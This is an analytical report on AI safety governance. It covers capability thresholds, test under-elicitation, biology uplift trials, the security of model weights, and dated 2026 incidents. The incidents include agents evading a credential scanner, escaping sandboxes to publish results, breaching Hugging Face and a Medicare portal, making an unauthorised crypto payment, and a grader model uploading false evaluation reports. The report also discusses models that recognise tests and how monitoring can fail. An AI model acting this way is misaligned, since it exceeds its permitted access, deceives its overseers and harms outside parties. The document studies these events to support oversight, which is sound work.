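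Human review is the bottleneck at two stages. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to its *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers then have to check the reports they receive, many of which turn out to matter little. Of 34 published reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, VulnCheck counted 19 that the maintainers decided were not vulnerabilities, six that they confirmed as low severity and nine still awaiting a decision. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products in the review, but its complaint about the burden on maintainers is consistent with Anthropic's account.

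A well-funded company can do much better with its own software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes Anthropic's repairs to its internal systems. An internal "security issue" may be much easier to fix than a flaw in a public project, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, Anthropic could assign paid staff to the work and did not need to persuade another organisation to accept a patch.

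Delay also increases the chance that someone else will find the same flaw. VulnCheck's count of duplicate findings rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before making them public. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Some serious flaws had already passed the old 90-day deadline without being made public.

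The head start may still have been useful, because GLM-5.3's users could not exploit flaws already patched when the model arrived, at least on updated machines. VulnCheck attributed 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found evidence of real attacks using only two of them. This could mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, that patches arrived in time, or that attacks went undetected. But when it launched a wider defence programme in October, Anthropic (2026) said Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, even though finding flaws was easier than ever.

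### Harms that people cannot learn from in time

Developers learn best from a model's use when failures are frequent enough to notice and mild enough to repair. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice to one user in a thousand, its developer can find examples quickly and check whether a change reduces them. But a catastrophe might occur only once in many millions of conversations, and the first one could do irreversible damage.

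A clean record can prove little about rare events. If *n* independent and similar uses produce no catastrophe, the standard 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the probability of a catastrophe per use is about 3/*n*. After a million such uses, the rate could still be about three in a million, and a billion further uses at that rate would produce about 3,000 catastrophes. The real uncertainty is greater, because attackers learn from one another and a change to the model can make the earlier record a poor guide.

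Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert argued that this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is reasonable evidence against predictions of immediate and widespread disaster. But investigators often can't tell which tool an attacker used, and a month is too short to show how often rare but very damaging attacks will occur.

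Supporters of learning from use can reply that large failures often follow smaller incidents. A company might notice users trying to obtain dangerous biological advice before anyone succeeds, or find a model evading restrictions during ordinary work, and then improve its safeguards. This helps only if the company recognises the warning and the danger develops gradually. There would be no such warning if a model behaved well until it had an opportunity to cause serious harm.

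Kapoor and colleagues can also reply that a gate offers little protection against rare catastrophes if other developers will release similar models anyway. Resilience would still help. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whichever model the attacker used. This is a strong argument for preparing early, but it does not show that a developer should release a model before the preparations are ready. If the capability will spread anyway, withholding it is most useful when defenders can do a lot in the time gained.

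Release followed by correction is easiest to justify for ordinary misuse of a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can usually restrict access again. If a model could help with cyberattacks, it is better to give defenders access first, since they need the capability to find weaknesses in their own systems. The case is weakest for models that could help with biological weapons, because one successful attack could kill many people, new defences may take years to develop, and patching the model afterwards would not undo the harm.

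Glasswing combined a delay before general release with learning from limited use. The partners got their head start only because Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else, and no written rule would have stopped a less cautious company with the same model from selling access on the first day.

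## Whether tests can find a dangerous capability in time

Anthropic could hold back Mythos Preview because its staff had found out what the model could do before any customer used it. Every capability gate depends on such a discovery, which has to come early because a developer that learns of a danger a week before it arrives may have no time to build protections.

### How much warning a developer needs

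A gate works only if the warning comes early enough for the developer to finish its safeguards before the danger arrives. Anthropic's first policy tried to ensure this with a sixfold buffer in effective compute and a new test after every fourfold increase. Whether those margins were wide enough depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, it takes log *b* / log *g* years to grow by a factor of *b*.

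In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. If the pace of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, as much as it otherwise would in two. The table applies both rates to the margins of 2023.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Sixfold buffer lasts | Fourfold test interval lasts | Warning left in the worst case |
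|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 7.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 81-fold | 4.9 months | 3.8 months | 1.1 months |

In the worst case, a model narrowly avoids triggering the warning at one test, and nobody notices the problem until the next test. These figures are only an illustration, since they assume steady growth and a well-placed warning. Anthropic's 2024 estimate of past growth, 35-fold a year, would make the sixfold buffer last about six months.

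The first policy also required a test every three months, which at either growth rate would come before the fourfold increase. The warning would then leave at least 6.8 months of the buffer with ninefold growth, but only 1.9 months with 81-fold growth. Doubling the pace therefore cuts the guaranteed warning by about 70 per cent, because the buffer shrinks while the time between tests stays at three months.

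For comparison, Anthropic was already building its ASL-3 deployment safeguards in October 2024 and activated them seven months later. A developer that needed seven months and started only after the warning would have been too late in all of these cases. Developers can avoid this by starting before the warning, as Anthropic did, but only if they know what to build. Karnofsky thought the safeguards for the next level might require a pause of several years, which a buffer of this size would not cover.

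In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR measured test results, which do not translate directly into effective compute. Outsiders cannot check much of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if the central estimate is right, a buffer of a given size now lasts about half as long as it did a year or two ago.

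Outside checks also take time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But its judgement came almost four months after 15 July, and a fourfold increase takes about that long at the faster rate in the table.

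### When tests underestimate a model

The arithmetic depends on testers bringing out everything a model can do. Failing to do so is called under-elicitation, and it makes the model look weaker than it is.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's exact terms. Two were procedural. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy. The other two affected how much the tests could show. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting (having the model work through a problem step by step) and best-of-N sampling (collecting several answers and keeping the best). In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. They could not predict a buffer with confidence using the company's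 techniques, so they had relied on observation and rough predictions.

Leaving out best-of-N sampling can greatly change a test result. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5 per cent of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but someone who makes 20 independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer has a 64 per cent chance of getting one. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and began keeping a systematic record of such gaps.

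Under-elicitation also uses up the buffer. Suppose weak elicitation makes a model perform as if it had a third of its real effective compute. A warning that should come at one sixth of the dangerous level then comes at half of it. If a model narrowly avoids that warning, a fourfold increase in effective compute before the next test takes it to almost twice the dangerous level, so the company learns of the danger only after passing it. A factor of three is plausible, since Anthropic informally used that figure in 2024 for a single year of improvements made after training.

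Anthropic judged that these shortcomings posed minimal risk in 2024 because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. In the policy it adopted that month, Anthropic asked testers to match the effort they would expect from an adversary. This is hard because testers have to finish before release, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

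Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Even a test that elicits models' abilities well becomes less useful once they answer nearly everything correctly, which researchers call saturation. The test is then too easy to distinguish between models that may differ greatly on harder problems. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, that model saturated many of Anthropic's concrete evaluations. The company still concluded that catastrophic risks were low, but had to rely more on judgement.

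Developers can write harder tests, but they may not do so as quickly as new models arrive. An outside review of a later model, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for novel weapons in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8. According to the review, the company's assessment depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work.

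Companies may not have time for that work. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than an earlier model, Mythos 5. Mahajan, in *Parv Mahajan's Shortform*, objects that Opus 5 roughly matched or beat Mythos 5 on almost every automated test, and that Anthropic had not run studies with human participants because it lacked the time. Mahajan agrees with the company's conclusions but calls the reasoning deeply flawed. The criticism is fair, because similar scores on automated tests suggest that two models are about equally dangerous but cannot rule out that the new one is more dangerous, especially if both score near the top of the scale.

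### From test scores to laboratory work

Written tests do not measure whether a person can choose the right materials, work with steady hands or recognise when a model's advice is mistaken. Researchers can measure some of this in an uplift trial, in which they give the model to one of two similar groups and compare the results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind at the time. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

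Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods, and had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

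The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | Ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
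| Completed the cell-growing task, among those who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Estimated success on a typical task, from a statistical model of all five | – | – | Ratio 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row shows no significant benefit from the models, but it is weak evidence that there was none. The interval includes both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent in the internet group and 40.4 per cent in the other group. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

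Less demanding measures showed some benefit. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more participants reached the stage with AI models than without them. Those with AI models also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. The last row of the table combines evidence from all five tasks and suggests a modest improvement, with an 85.5 per cent probability that there was any improvement. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

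The trial also shows how users can get less help from a model than it is capable of giving. Participants often received wrong DNA sequences and supply lists, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Two in five of those with AI models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. People who used the models more did not do better. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations: existing tests may exaggerate how useful models are to beginners, and participants might have done more with better training in using the models.

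This result cannot show what beginners could do with a model released in late 2026. The participants mostly used models from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation. They also had a working laboratory and ready supplies, and never had to combine the tasks into one project, so the trial left out some of the obstacles a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. The trial does provide a baseline for later studies and good evidence that high scores on written tests did not bring comparable success in a laboratory in 2025.

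A careful trial is also slow. Nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication, and two companies released new models before the sessions ended. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would have risen just over fourfold in that time. A company that waited for such a trial before every decision would reach its next scheduled test before it had the results of the last one. Developers therefore have to rely on quicker, less realistic tests or add safeguards before the evidence is complete.

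Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes two later uplift trials, one on virology protocols and the other on a catastrophic biology scenario. According to the summary of the system card, the model had probably crossed the threshold for help with known weapons. By then, the harder question was whether models could help experts develop new ones.

### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

A model crosses CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, if it can replace scarce experts. Anthropic has decided several times in 2026, with varying confidence, that a new model had not crossed it. In June, the company called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold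 either.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which people used the model on demanding scientific tasks. One task concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 days. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths task said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

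No report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how original small changes to existing work were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

These results support the decision that the model was below the threshold, since a team could hardly replace a world-class specialist with an adviser whose plans score 3 out of 10. They are much weaker evidence of how far below it the model was. The graders estimated the time saved rather than measuring it against a group working without the model. That estimate nearly doubled from one model to the other, but every report scored low for feasibility, and it is unclear how Anthropic would weigh these two results.

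Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 was probably below the threshold, but wants Anthropic to say what higher number would have triggered it. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining failures, which could produce a sudden jump in capability, and he doubts this method would detect the jump in advance. His doubt is reasonable. If a model has most of the skills an expert needs but lacks judgement, an improvement in judgement alone could make it dangerous, and its scores on the other skills would give little warning.

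A mistake about Mythos 5.2 would at least have less effect than one about an unprotected model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), only Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, is available to everyone, and organisations doing biomedical research have to apply for Mythos 5.2. So even if a warning came late, some of the protections the threshold calls for would already be in place.

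Adding lower thresholds is one way to get an earlier warning. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a single final threshold makes it easier to conclude that a model has not crossed it, because any missing skill counts as evidence of safety. With intermediate levels, partial evidence would be enough to require a response, and the company would have to justify doing nothing. It would also have to choose the levels before seeing the results. For example, a company could promise to extend its safeguards once a model saved experts ten working days on a task like the one above, or once a report scored 5 for feasibility. By the graders' estimate, Mythos 5.2 would have met the first condition but not the second.

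Intermediate levels would cause more false alarms, and someone would still have to choose the numbers with little evidence. But these levels would make it harder to explain away each result in isolation, and outsiders could see when a company had changed a threshold. Anthropic accepts part of the idea, stating in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible for automated research.

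### Forecasting a capability before training

A developer could get the longest warning by predicting a model's capabilities before training it. Some properties are fairly predictable. A model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as training computation increases, and developers can estimate that curve from smaller models. Broad measures of ability, which average over many tasks, also tend to follow trends. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the AI research abilities of Mythos 5 were on the trend it had expected.

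Trends can change speed, though. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, by how long those tasks take human experts. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post that analyses METR's 2026 update, this length used to double about every seven months, a little more than threefold growth a year, but had since begun to grow about tenfold a year. If a developer's model can manage one-hour tasks, the old trend puts a successor that can manage 40-hour tasks about 37 months away, and the new trend about 19. A company that had planned its safeguards around the first figure would have about half the time it expected. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, so a forecaster who adopted the new rate could predict the capability too early.

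Specific skills are harder to predict than averages. One reason is that dangerous tasks usually have many steps, and a person can fail at any of them. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task about 1 per cent of the time. Its success rate on the whole task rises to 12 per cent if it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and to 82 per cent if it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. The model improves gradually at each step, but a test that counts only complete successes shows almost nothing for a long time and then a rapid rise.

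Testers can get earlier warning by measuring each step, and Hong and colleagues used this method to find effects that did not show up in the completion rate. But testers need to know the steps and have enough examples of each. The method also fails if a new tool or technique lets the model skip the step that used to stop it. Anthropic's August report lists the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale as one of its limitations.

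Cybersecurity is a recent example of uneven progress. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research organisation Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with other models on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in developing exploits, which turn a known flaw into a working attack. Defenders could not have predicted such a large improvement in this skill from a forecast of the model's general ability.

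Predicting what people will do with a model is harder still, and the errors can overstate the danger as well as understate it. Before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial were known, Hong and colleagues asked a panel of biology experts and skilled forecasters to predict them. The panel expected 12 per cent of participants with only the internet to complete the core tasks, and 27 per cent of those with AI models. Fewer than 7 per cent of participants in either group completed them.

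## What can still be controlled once a capability exists

Forecasts and tests sometimes fail, so a developer may discover that it has built a model more dangerous than it planned for. Whether later commitments can control such a model depends mostly on who holds the weights, though some supporters of early gates conclude that no later commitment can.

### Models on the developer's own machines

A developer that serves a model over the internet handles every request itself, so it can narrow or withdraw access, update its filters and interrupt a single session. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that can stop a conversation after reviewing the reasoning and actions of an agent, which is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often using other software. The system lets actions proceed while it checks them, so it may stop an agent only after the agent has done something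 harmful. OpenAI also warns that the system can miss problems.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused a model that only its own staff were using, repaired it and brought it back. OpenAI had trained the model to work alone for very long periods, and during this limited use it did things that the existing tests had not caught. When a security scanner blocked it from using a credential, for example, it disguised the credential and tried again. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately.

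OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company restored limited access. It rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. That rating was lenient for one missed action, a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine and did no damage only because it timed out.

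Pausing the model could not take back what it had already made public. OpenAI had assigned it to a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then submitted its method to the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The method was harmless, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a way to make a pathogen more dangerous.

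Later commitments can still provide some control over a capability in models of this kind, because a developer that notices the problem and is willing to act can prevent most further use.

### Published weights

None of these controls works once the developer publishes the weights, because people run copies on their own machines. Users can also remove the built-in safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. Many legitimate users value this independence because they can adapt the model to their needs and no company can take it away.

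After a model is published, society can still defend whatever it threatens. Software companies can fix the flaws it might exploit, for example, but a fix also reveals the flaw. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. Firefox's developers had published the code for some security fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Developers can reduce this danger by delivering fixes faster, but they cannot stop anyone from using GLM-5.3 to study the fixes.

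### Stolen weights

A developer has no more control over a stolen copy of a model than over a published one. A thief may keep the copy private, so fewer people would have it, but the developer might then never learn of the theft and could not warn anyone.

In a 2024 RAND report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the usual way of grading protection against the theft of model weights. They identified 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that one of them runs. They also defined five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 professional criminals looking for easy targets, and Level 3 criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and Level 5 should stop even those agencies' top-priority operations.

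The highest level, Level 5, requires protection against the most capable attackers. SecurityWeek quotes the report's conclusion that this is "currently not feasible" for models connected to the internet. Two years after the report, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of the requirements for Level 5, but this does not show that any data centre can meet them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most frontier developers are between Levels 2 and 3, and that a few may have begun work on Level 4. The estimate is informal, and companies do not publish the information needed to check it.

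A developer that serves a model to customers can withdraw access at any time, but the connection that customers use also makes the weights harder to protect. Withdrawing access does not end the risk of theft, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* observes, because the company still has the weights. Deleting the weights would end that risk, as long as nobody had already taken a copy.

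Even if a company deletes a model, the knowledge of how to build it remains. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that someone can pass on parts of it in a brief conversation. A company can secure a file of weights much more easily than an idea that hundreds of its staff understand.

### Why release may be the wrong place for a gate

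METR argued in January 2025 that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. At the time, many safety frameworks concentrated on testing models before public release. Car and toy makers also test their products before selling them, and METR accepts that this makes sense when the main danger is to the buyer.

A thief could steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. Employees could misuse the model in secret, perhaps for ideological reasons. The model could also pursue unintended goals, and might do so during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. A test just before release would come too late to prevent any of these. METR compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require strong security long before anyone uses the product.

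METR wanted companies to keep testing models before release, but also to forecast capabilities before training, avoid building models that their protections could not handle, and test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also called for better monitoring of internal use, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more disclosure about unreleased models. Without that disclosure, the public could be exposed to risks from a model it did not know existed.

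Internal use has grown quickly since then, particularly in AI research. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI R&D work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of it.

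To produce the estimate, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged how much of it was automated. Outsiders can't easily check ratings given by a company's own model. The rise may also look more abrupt than the underlying change, because if Claude was already collaborating on most tasks, a modest improvement could have moved many of them into the "leading" category at once. An increase is still plausible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data about 20 per cent of the time. Fifteen months later they succeeded at nearly all the tasks in the same test.

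People directly check only a tiny part of what Anthropic's agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion of its agents' decisions in August and that its live monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 20,000 actions. Each week, another system flags about 100,000 transcripts of finished work, and the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to human reviewers.

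If a model that does AI research introduces a flaw into its successor's training, withdrawing the first model will not remove the flaw. This is one reason some people propose that developers wait before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Anthropic's Risk Reports now also cover some internal models, but they come out every few months, which is too slow to stop an agent that is already misbehaving.

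### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

In 2025, METR had to rely largely on hypothetical cases. A year later, there were real incidents involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious one, which began while the company was training research models it did not intend to release.

OpenAI had tried to isolate many of these agents from one another and from the internet. On 12 May, one of them left a note for other agents in a shared system for distributing software, and on 26 May an agent used the same system to reach the internet. One team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand its significance. After the agents' activity crashed the system on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its cybersecurity tests.

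By 8 July, the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. While looking for answers to test problems they could not solve, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They obtained limited private data and took control of some of its servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and by then agents had also gained full control of one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

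An unreleased model carried out most of the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship before GPT-6 Astra, played a smaller part by reproducing one of the attacks and copying some private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI could still stop the agents once it discovered their intrusions. It ended the tests, quarantined the research model's weights and paused a form of training on the newest models that it intended to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. These steps prevented those agents from intruding further, but Hugging Face had already lost control of its data.

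OpenAI also had safeguards that would probably have helped earlier. In a later experiment, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 when OpenAI added the instructions and controls it uses for customers. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Neither protection was running, because OpenAI had not extended all of its public products' safeguards to internal tests. This is strong evidence for METR's argument. OpenAI was running the tests partly to decide what safeguards a release would need, so a gate at release could not protect anyone from the tests.

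Monitoring written reasoning may also become less effective. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations of Astra showed a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning could reveal about potential misbehaviour. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

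OpenAI took much longer to notice a breach in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from government emails and text messages. On 19 June, an internal agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from another Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next day.

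OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later in September and said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October. Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In the latest case, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload false reports about an evaluation. The table compares four of the incidents.

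| Incident | Model | When it happened | Discovery and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Mainly an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role | July | OpenAI found its agents' role on 20 July and announced it the next day |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | An internal agent without the usual public safeguards | 19 June | OpenAI documented it by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September |
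| Unauthorised download of 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website | An internal model | June | OpenAI published the case in mid-October |
| Unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | A model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family, during testing | 26 June | OpenAI found it in September and published it in mid-October |

Outsiders exposed at least one episode before OpenAI did. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with six reports.

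Another developer's models have caused similar concern. The UK's AI Security Institute tested agents that had live internet access but were allowed to attack only a simulated network. OpenAI reports that two of the 19 events the institute identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 involved another developer's models. These events are separate from OpenAI's own 19 cases.

The known damage from these incidents was limited, and OpenAI could restrict the models once it knew what they had done. But it often learned of an incident only weeks or months later, and until then its ability to switch off a model was of little use.

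### How long one company's restraint can last

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI warned that many other developers' models, including open ones, would soon have comparable capabilities. The newest measurement supports this. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in its cybersecurity index, scored as high as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. In August, Semafor reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a similar lag of four to seven months.

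How far open models lag behind the leading models depends on what researchers measure. Epoch AI found that the lag in general capability averaged four months between January and May 2026. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for tests that anyone can read, so public tests may make open models look closer to the leading models than they are.

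The history of Claude Mythos Preview fits the newer cybersecurity estimates. GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it in one test of building exploits, became available for download about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a little over six months after its staff began using the model.

Withholding a model for half a year delays the spread of its capabilities but does not prevent it. The delay also does not protect against theft or internal misuse if the company's staff continue to use the model.

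The lag could change, however, if companies that publish weights waited longer, as Zhipu AI briefly did with GLM-5.3. Leading developers could also influence it by protecting their models and making their methods harder to copy, but they cannot decide when someone else will publish a similar model. The table compares what a developer can still do in each situation with what it cannot reverse.

| Form of deployment | What the developer can still do | What it cannot undo |
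|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Pause the model, restrict staff access or delete the weights | Damage to outside systems, information already made public, and the model's influence on later models that the company keeps |
| Served to vetted users | Remove a user, narrow the permitted uses or withdraw the model | Harm already done and knowledge that users have gained |
| Served to the public | Update filters, close accounts, disable features or withdraw the model | Harm already done and knowledge that has reached many more people |
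| Weights stolen | Secure the remaining copies, alert the authorities and help defenders prepare | The thief's possession of the model and any further copies |
| Weights published | Publish a safer version and help defenders prepare | Every copy already downloaded, including those without safeguards |

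## What companies did when their thresholds were reached

A company that still holds a model's weights can restrict the model, but it may not want to. Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have each had to apply their own safety rules to models they wanted to release. Sometimes they added the promised safeguards, but other times they changed the rule, interpreted it narrowly or broke it.

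### Anthropic's first ASL-3 model

Anthropic started work on its ASL-3 safeguards before any model clearly needed them. Early in 2025 it judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below its threshold for weapons assistance, but noticed some improvement on test tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to apply the ASL-3 standard to its next leading model even if tests had not shown this was necessary. It expected the first version of the safeguards to have faults and wanted time to fix them.

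That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic launched on 22 May 2025. It clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* calls the decision proactive because the company had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. But since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had also required the safeguards for any model the company could not show was far enough below the threshold, and it could not show this for Opus 4.

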